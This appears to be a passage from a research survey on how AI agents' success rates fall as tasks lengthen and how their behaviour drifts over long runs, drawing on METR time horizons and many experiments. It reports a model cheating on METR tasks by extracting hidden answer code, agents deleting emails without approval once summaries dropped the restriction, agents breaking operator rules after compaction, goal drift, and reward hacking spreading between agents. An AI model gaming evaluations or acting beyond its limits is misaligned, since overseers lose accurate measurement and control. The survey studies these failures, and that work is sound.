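The most detailed public evidence on how success changes with task length comes from METR's time horizons. METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people on it and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), there are typically about four human attempts per task, but 29 percent of the 228 tasks had no valid timings, so METR used an expert's estimate for those. Each agent then tries each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

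For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes.

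The 12-hour estimate is rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. The suite had too few long tasks to show where the model's ability ran out, which is also why METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take it on.

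Cheating has made some newer models even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. As of August, it had also given no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It cites limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps.

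METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent working at four times human speed would finish a 40-hour task in ten hours, about a fiftieth of the operator's run.

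Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google report about research work inside the companies. Naam projected an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while the companies' own central estimates were roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, a difference of 133 and 177 times. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a different capability index, but a gap is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

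### Half-lives and falling hazards

An agent that can do eight hours of work often can't do 16. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offered a simple explanation. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

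Under a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a 70th. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

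In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve. The hazard rate falls over time if the shape parameter k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every task length, but their k had hardly changed.

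The difference is large away from the 50% point, as a worked example shows for an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Chance of finishing a 120-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

A falling hazard therefore makes an agent look better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than its half-life would suggest.

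Hamilton could not tell from the data whether the Weibull curve or METR's logistic curve was right. Each fitted seven of the models better than the other did. When METR tested both curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, the two predicted about equally well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did slightly better than either. The Weibull and logistic curves nearly coincide where most of the data lies but differ at the ends. Ord notes that the Weibull fit can put the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic estimate, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

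### Safer runs or easier tasks

METR scores each attempt once, at the end, so the fits compare success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks, not the same run at hour one and hour ten. A falling hazard rate in METR's data therefore need not mean that any run gets safer as it goes on.

Ord had raised this problem in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour, and the other half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour. In the first hour, 32 percent of all attempts fail. By the tenth hour almost every attempt at a hard task has already failed, so only about 1 percent of the remaining attempts fail in that hour. A curve fitted to all the attempts would show a steeply falling hazard, although the hazard never changed within any single run. The same effect may partly explain the low value for people, since their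 results mix workers of different skill.

METR's tasks seem to be a mixture of some that an agent reliably completes and others that it reliably fails. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed at another third. If the agent had a 50 percent chance of success on every task at the horizon, only about 3 percent of tasks would come out all passes or all failures over METR's usual six attempts. Whether the agent succeeds therefore depends much more on which task it gets than on luck during the run.

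Nguyen and Fithian found another sign that mistakes accumulating over time are not the main cause of failure. They estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and compared that with how long the task takes a human. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. If accumulating mistakes were the main cause, a 30-minute task should have been clearly harder than a two-minute one, because it gives an agent about 15 times as long to make them.

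Errors in the task lengths can also make a hazard appear to fall. When some tasks are shorter than their labels and others longer, measured success falls more gradually as labeled length increases, and the fitted k comes out too low. The errors are large. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. It also estimated what the horizons would have been without this noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's Weibull results imply a k of about 0.5 before the correction and about 0.66 after it, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

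ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend across models is much firmer than the horizon estimate for any one model.

The easiest tasks strongly affect the fitted slope. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 80% horizon therefore rose from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to nearly a quarter, much closer to the third that a constant hazard predicts. Failures on such short tasks are a real problem, but they don't show how likely a model is to fail ten hours into a long task.

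To separate a change in the hazard rate from a change in the tasks, researchers need to lengthen one task while keeping its steps equally hard. METR's data doesn't justify assuming that the hazard rate rises during a run or relying on it to fall.

### Three weeks under different hazard rates

The operator can still calculate how much the answer depends on k. Let H(t) be the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up from the start of a run to time t, so that the chance of reaching t without a failure is e^(−H(t)). A Weibull curve has

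H(t) = c × t^k

With t in hours, each one-hour test has a cumulative hazard of c, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The chance of passing all 1,000 tests is e^(−1000c), which drops to 5 percent when c is about 0.003, the same limit as before. At 95 percent confidence, the chance of finishing the 504-hour run is then at least e^(−0.003 × 504^k).

| Shape parameter k | Risk in hour 504 compared with hour one | Guaranteed chance of finishing 504 hours | Passed one-hour tests needed to guarantee 90% |
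|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 times | 88% | 1,200 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 times | 79% | 2,200 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 times | 44% | 7,700 |
| 1 | the same | 22% | 14,300 |
| 1.2 | 4.2 times | 0.5% | 50,000 |
| 2 | 1,007 times | effectively nil | 7.2 million |

With k = 1.2, the agent is only about four times as likely to fail in its last hour as in its first. An operator could easily overlook this gradual increase, yet it cuts the guarantee from 22 percent to half a percent. The row for k = 2 shows the same growth as Ross and Bagnell's worst case, in which mistakes grow with the square of the run's length.

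Hamilton's k values of 0.6 to 0.9 do not carry over to the table, because they describe success across different tasks, measured in human working time, while the table uses the hazard of one agent over its own running hours. If they did carry over, they would put the operator in the top half of the table, with a guarantee of 44 to 88 percent.

The choice between Weibull and logistic curves has little effect here, although it matters a great deal for 99% horizons. If the operator replaces the Weibull curve with a logistic one and sets both k and β to 0.6, the guarantee changes from 88 to 89 percent. The difference is small because the operator extrapolates up from a very low first-hour failure rate, whereas extrapolating down from a 50% horizon magnifies the difference between the curves.

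One-hour tests cannot show which row applies. The chance of passing all 1,000 depends only on c, so a clean record is equally likely for every value of k. If some tests had failed, the failure times would have shown whether the hazard rate was rising or falling within the first hour, but not whether that pattern continued afterward. The Patriot's hazard didn't follow any single value of k, because it jumped after about 20 hours of running.

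With longer tests, the result depends less on k, even if the total test time is the same. Suppose the operator spends about 1,000 hours on 42 one-day tests, and the agent passes them all. If k is 1.2, the guaranteed chance of finishing the run rises from 0.5 to 6 percent. If k is 0.7, it drops from 79 to 55 percent, because there are fewer tests and the risk is concentrated at the start. With two clean runs of the full 504 hours, the guaranteed chance is 22 percent whatever the value of k, even for a fault like the Patriot's, provided the test runs were like the real one.

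## Experiments that make the task longer

Unlike METR, some researchers use tasks that a program can extend to any length, such as adding up ten numbers or a hundred. The steps stay equally hard, so a change in the failure rate is probably due to the task's length.

### The same steps inside a longer task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) has one of the cleanest designs. A model receives a starting number and a chain of calculations, each of which uses the previous result. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version. In a pilot, the model attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. That is a failure rate of about 0.6 percent per step in the short version and 1.4 percent over the same steps in the long one.

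The operator's calculation assumes that the first hour of a three-week run carries the same risk as a one-hour test. The pilot involved only arithmetic, but it suggests that the size of the whole job can affect even the first steps. An operator could allow for this with little extra effort by giving the agent the full three-week assignment in each test and stopping it after an hour.

### From two tool calls to 16

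*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of task. In three of them, the model gets one instruction at a time and updates account balances, tracks a variable among distractions, or edits a short string. In the fourth, the model follows a hidden chain by calling a tool. Each call reveals only the next link, so the model can't plan the route in advance. A program checks every answer.

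Seven of the nine models followed the chain perfectly over two calls. Over 16 calls, none succeeded more than a third of the time.

| Model | 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
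| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

All the scores are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from 15 runs. With so few runs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 82 percent, and chance may explain why Qwen2.5 7B seems to improve between four calls and 16. The overall collapse in scores is much too large to be chance.

The drop is also steeper than a constant hazard rate would produce. Qwen2.5 72B scored 87 percent at eight calls, so a constant rate would have put it at about 75 percent at 16, but it scored 13 percent. Across all four kinds of task, Mittal found that a constant hazard rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the model did well up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

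Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rate rises. This doesn't follow, because the hazard rate concerns the first failure, whereas accuracy per step also counts the steps after it. Once an account balance is wrong, later balances built on it will be wrong too, even if the model does every later sum correctly. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a first error, so accuracy could have fallen this way under a constant hazard rate.

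In another comparison, Mittal shortened the history that the model could see, while carrying forward the current state of the task. Each doubling of the task's length cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps rather than the amount of text.

The models are small or old, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, and the commercial ones are GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many calls a model from late 2026 could manage. The paper's projections for longer jobs are also unreliable, because they don't match its own formula. Mittal takes an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 percent success over eight steps and 24 percent over 100. The formula gives about 2 percent for eight steps (0.61 to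 the power of 8) and practically zero for 100.

### Longer jobs that resemble real work

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) used more realistic tasks and somewhat stronger models. It sorted 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing into four groups by how long they would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) completed 23,392 runs. The average success rate fell from 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 percent on the longest.

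DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 passed 93 or 94 percent of the shortest tasks and 80 to 83 percent of the longest. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score of any model on the shortest tasks, 94.9 percent, but dropped to 66.7 percent on the longest. An operator choosing a model by its short-test score would have picked GLM-4.5 Air over three models that did better on the longest tasks.

The four groups contain different tasks, so they differ in difficulty as well as length, as in METR's data. On a score that gives partial credit, programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task that takes a person as long.

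They also argue that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. To test this, they assume that tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group are four times as long as the shortest ones, and raise a model's success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power. This predicts 33 percent for Qwen3 30B, which scored 22 percent. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. The factor of four is a rough guess, so the data do not show whether the failure rate rises or falls with task length.

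Newer models also do worse on longer jobs. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take under 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10 percent of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) compares 120 tasks within six families and measures length by the number of actions in a reference solution, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't count. Agents again succeeded less often on longer tasks, although the paper cautions that this does not prove length was the cause.

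*Multi-step SWE* (2026) comes closer to the operator's problem because its coding agents have to keep building on their own code. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8 percent of the steps but got every step right in only 18.5 percent of runs. Across all nine models, the share of steps passed fell from 40.7 to 27.8 percent over the course of a task. Later steps may have been harder, or the agents may have been struggling with flaws in code they had written earlier.

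### When a model can see its own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether new errors become more likely as a task goes on, using a simple task that needs no plan and no outside knowledge. The model has a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in over half of its runs.

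Sinha and colleagues mark a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Old errors therefore don't count against later turns, whereas they can in Mittal's measure. Accuracy per turn still fell, so the models were making new errors more often.

The team then replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, varying how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn one, which suggests that length alone reduces their accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the more errors the team put into the history, the worse the models did, including the largest. One explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is most likely to continue with more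 of them.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when the history contained only wrong answers as when it contained none. They were trained by trial and error to get answers right, which may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The software also deletes their working from earlier turns. Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. When Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent success, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that had to answer immediately couldn't add more than six.

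The strongest agents in late 2026 use reasoning models, so this effect is probably weaker than it was, but it may persist in long runs. The team noticed that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers because the whole list of words was still in view. An agent at hour 300 often has only its own notes, and if a note is wrong, the material needed to correct it may no longer be available.

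Some evidence suggests that repeated mistakes are common in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read another team's annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that the failures resembled the effect in about 20 percent of cases on general assistant tasks, 33 percent on simulated shopping and 48 percent on simulated household chores. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

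Their findings on memory seem to contradict Mittal's. A model without reasoning did better when they let it see only its most recent turns. In the running-total task, the last answer contains everything the model needs, so deleting older turns removes old mistakes and loses nothing. Mittal suggests that shortening the history removed earlier reasoning the models still relied on. Khanal and colleagues gave all ten of their models a notepad. On the longer tasks, it made six of them worse and helped none.

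### A million steps without an error

Errors don't have to build up if something removes them at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, completed the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

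Each call to the model handled one move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. It saw nothing else from earlier in the run. For every move, the system called the model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other answer. If a single call is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

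p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose one call in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, making a million correct moves in a row would be practically impossible. A two-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 35 percent chance of finishing the puzzle. With a three-vote lead, the error rate is about one in a billion and the chance of finishing is 99.9 percent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting.

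Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a random sample of steps, then chose a three-vote lead before starting the run. They used short tests to justify a very long run, as the operator hopes to do, and it worked. They could do this because every step of the run was also a short test. Each was a fresh call on a position like the sampled ones, with no history except a position that had already won a vote.

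The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, so that a second call is no more likely to go wrong on a move that the first call got wrong than on any other. The team checked this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, when the team counted overlong and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding those answers removed some of these double errors. One move took 18 votes to settle, though the right answer won. In the wrong answers that the paper prints for that move, the model read the disks on one peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2.

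If most calls had made that mistake, it would have won the vote. When the probability p that a call is correct falls below 0.5, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such step can ruin a million-step run. Repeated calls to one model are prone to this kind of common-cause failure. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally in their running-total task.

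Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. This is possible in the Towers of Hanoi because there is only one correct next move under the given strategy, but two good replies to a customer may share almost no words. The puzzle's entire state fits in a short list, and ordinary code could solve it, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. An operator may be able to isolate similar parts of a three-week job, such as copying figures between files or checking backups, but nobody has shown that the whole job can be split into such parts.

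### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 recent models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When the test required four correct answers to each of the four variants, 16 in all, the average for those five fell to 86 percent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

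The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary work. The pattern of failures is more informative, because errors cluster on particular questions. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its errors independently, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 60 percent of families, and the actual figure is much higher. On average across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which voting would not fix.

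Switching between models is of limited help because different models can fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Most wrong answers involved misreading an image, so a text-only agent may have different weaknesses, but the operator has no reason to assume that different models' errors are independent.

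Consistency is also low in tasks with several steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on general assistant and customer service tasks. They turned down the models' randomness where the settings allowed it. For a task that an agent passes with frequency p, their consistency score is

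(2p − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score is 1 if an agent always passes or always fails a task, and 0 if it passes half the time. Passing four times out of five gives 0.36. Average scores were low even for the newest models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers combined this score with other measures, such as whether an agent copes with a reworded request, and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose considerably. Recent models did break fewer rules and judge their own chances of success better. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and one benchmark had just 26 usable tasks.

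An operator who repeats tasks to check for consistency can fit fewer different tasks into 1,000 tests, and may leave out a task that the agent always fails.

### Short runs with one right answer

Most of these experiments last minutes or hours. Mittal's longest tasks had 32 steps, and Khanal and colleagues stopped their agents after at most 70, while the operator's three-week run could involve about 23,700 tool calls. Meyerson's team far exceeded that number, but only by giving the model no memory that could go wrong. A few hours of testing is unlikely to include an expired password, a full disk, a customer who changes their mind or a gradual change in the agent's aims or conduct.

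Nearly all the tasks have one right answer, so a program can mark them, but this also makes every step count equally. In real work, a few actions can matter far more than the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The agent could not take the message back, but a per-step accuracy rate would count it the same as any other mistake.

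The same paper points out that failure can make a run longer. An agent that keeps failing and retrying can turn a 20-operation task into one of 80, so the number of steps in a record is partly a result of the errors. An analyst who simply compares long and short runs in records of agents at work will therefore tend to overestimate how much length harms performance. Experiments with a fixed task length avoid this problem.

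## Experiments on how behaviour changes over days of running

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed targets during long watches. Volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half-hour. Later studies found the same decline in many kinds of monitoring work, and employers deal with it through shifts and breaks.

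A language model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so the same text produces the same range of responses at hour 300 as at hour one. But by hour 300, an agent is reading a long or summarised history, its own notes, the results of its earlier choices and perhaps messages from other agents. Any of these can cause drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or aims during a run without any change to the model itself. Restarting the agent clears its context, but it then rereads its files, so a restart only partly resets it.

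Few experiments on drift last for days. Most researchers save time by forcing an early summary, planting a faulty note, or supplying a bad history, then recording what the agent does next.

### Rules lost in summaries

When a session nears the limit of the context window, most agent software has a model summarise the history, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. It is meant to keep the work going, so the summary usually preserves the goal and the next steps but may omit a restriction on how the agent may pursue them.

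Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent review an inbox and suggest deletions, but told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarised. A scripted user then wrote something like "continue", without approving any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37 percent). It did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the restriction (8 percent).

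Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found almost the same proportion with seven other models. Each agent received a rule, did some routine work, and then got a request that would break the rule. No agent broke the rule while it was in view, but after one summary, agents broke it 30 percent of the time. In a closer check of 81 sessions, agents never broke the rule when the summary included it, but broke it 40 percent of the time when the summary omitted it.

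Violation rates ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of sessions when it worked from its own summaries but in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who tests only the model that acts could therefore miss the cause of the failure.

After a summary, violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or an approved server region. They rose by 50 percentage points, compared with six points for general safety norms such as not reading out secret keys, which models often follow without being told. A good score on a general safety test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will still follow the operator's own rules three weeks into a run.

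Summarising an agent's instructions repeatedly loses more of them than summarising once. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) applied Claude Code's summary command to 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for real agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53 percent of the safety rules after one round and 10 percent after five. The agent in the Salesforce trial had its context reset 47 times in ten days. At that rate, it would have about 99 resets in three weeks.

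That agent resumed from files, which avoids much of the problem. When Chen stored the rules outside the history and put them back after every summary, violations returned to zero. Rules in the system message, which many products keep intact, did not decay. A tool by Wang, Zhang and colleagues that extracts restrictions and stores them separately preserved over 90 percent of them, while ordinary summaries preserved an average of 17 percent. But simply repeating the restriction to the inbox agent after the summary did not always restore its original behaviour, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the team's 100 sessions.

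The share of restrictions that a summary keeps also depends on the length of the session before it. In one set of tool-using sessions, summaries of 10,000-token sessions kept up to about 90 percent of the restrictions, and the share fell as the sessions grew towards 100,000 tokens. A tester who triggers summaries early to save time would therefore overestimate how many restrictions are kept in longer sessions.

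Summaries do not harm every agent. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that they barely changed how the strongest group of data-analysis agents worked, although in one weaker group the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11 to 23 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher on one benchmark with summaries than without.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that summarises only the latest stretch of work and discards older summaries instead of summarising them again. It remained effective in coding sessions of millions of tokens. With this method, a restriction set on the first day disappears unless the agent happens to repeat it or the operator stores it elsewhere.

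### Notes reread as facts

Once an agent has cleared its history, it may have nothing to check its notes against. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) altered agents' notes by hand in the middle of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. When the search results behind a fact were still in the conversation, the agent often noticed that the note was wrong. When the agent had written the fact down before clearing its history, the agent never recovered.

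*MemDoctor* (2026) measured the effect of false records in the memory of a model that answers questions about long conversations with images. The false records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points. At the end of the conversation, 80 percent of them were still in memory, and 97 percent of the wrong answers quoted one. False records raised the failure rate by 68 points when the model had no other evidence, but by only ten when another record or a saved image supported the right answer. Keeping original documents alongside an agent's notes therefore looks like an easy precaution, though the experiment covered only one model.

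Agents also write general rules for themselves, and a mistaken rule can outlive its own deletion. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe the loop:

1. The agent draws a faulty rule from its experience.
2. It follows the rule, and its records now contain the resulting actions.
3. It later derives new rules from those records, and the error reappears in them.

Deleting the original rule does not remove the records that it shaped. The team compared memory designs in three simulated environments with three models each. Agents that kept both records and rules did worse than agents that kept only records in seven of the nine comparisons. Both exceptions came from Gemma 4, the model that scored highest without memory. Agents that kept the records, wrote fresh advice for each task and then discarded the advice did best in seven of the nine.

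A loss of performance can take many runs to appear. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 executions when its initial memory contained errors.

### Old instructions and recent events

An agent may gradually stop following its instructions even when it can still see them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, while news and emails pushed it towards the opposite goal. They scored drift from zero to one, based on how much less the agent invested in line with its goal than it did without this pressure. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A firmer instruction to ignore the other goal completely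 reduced drift significantly in every case.

Agents had more trouble changing goals than sticking to one. In another version of the experiment, the agent had to pursue profits, notice when it had reached a target, and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases over 240 runs with profit phases of up to 64 steps. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell their old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. Such omissions are hard for an operator to spot, because a log of actions does not show what the agent should have done.

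Arike and colleagues tested whether the drift occurs because the instruction lies further and further back in the text. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone explains little of it. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. That suggests the models were imitating their past conduct, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

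In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal over 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations.

In some models, recent messages could still outweigh the original instruction. When a user's message directly contradicted the goal in the system message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Following the user is not always a fault, since people change their minds, but it means that whoever messages an unattended agent last can more easily change its goal.

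This test predicted drift in the other experiments poorly. Qwen3-235B mostly kept to the original goal here but drifted in several of the others, and the Gemini models did roughly the opposite. An operator therefore cannot replace a long test with a quick check of which instruction an agent obeys.

### Copying earlier conduct

The newer models were much less stable when they inherited another model's history. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, then had a newer model take over for ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, usually further. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. After a longer handover in which the goal had changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

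Operators can create this situation without noticing, for example by giving routine work to a cheap model and calling in a better one when something goes wrong. The effect depends on the job. When the team repeated the handover in a simulated emergency department, where the agent only had to put patients in order, most of the models recovered fully. The samples were small, with ten runs per experiment for the fund and five for the emergency department.

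A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the system message to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on usually adopted the new goal. Sinha and colleagues found a similar difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models in their running-total task.

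### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a team read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating passes between them. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

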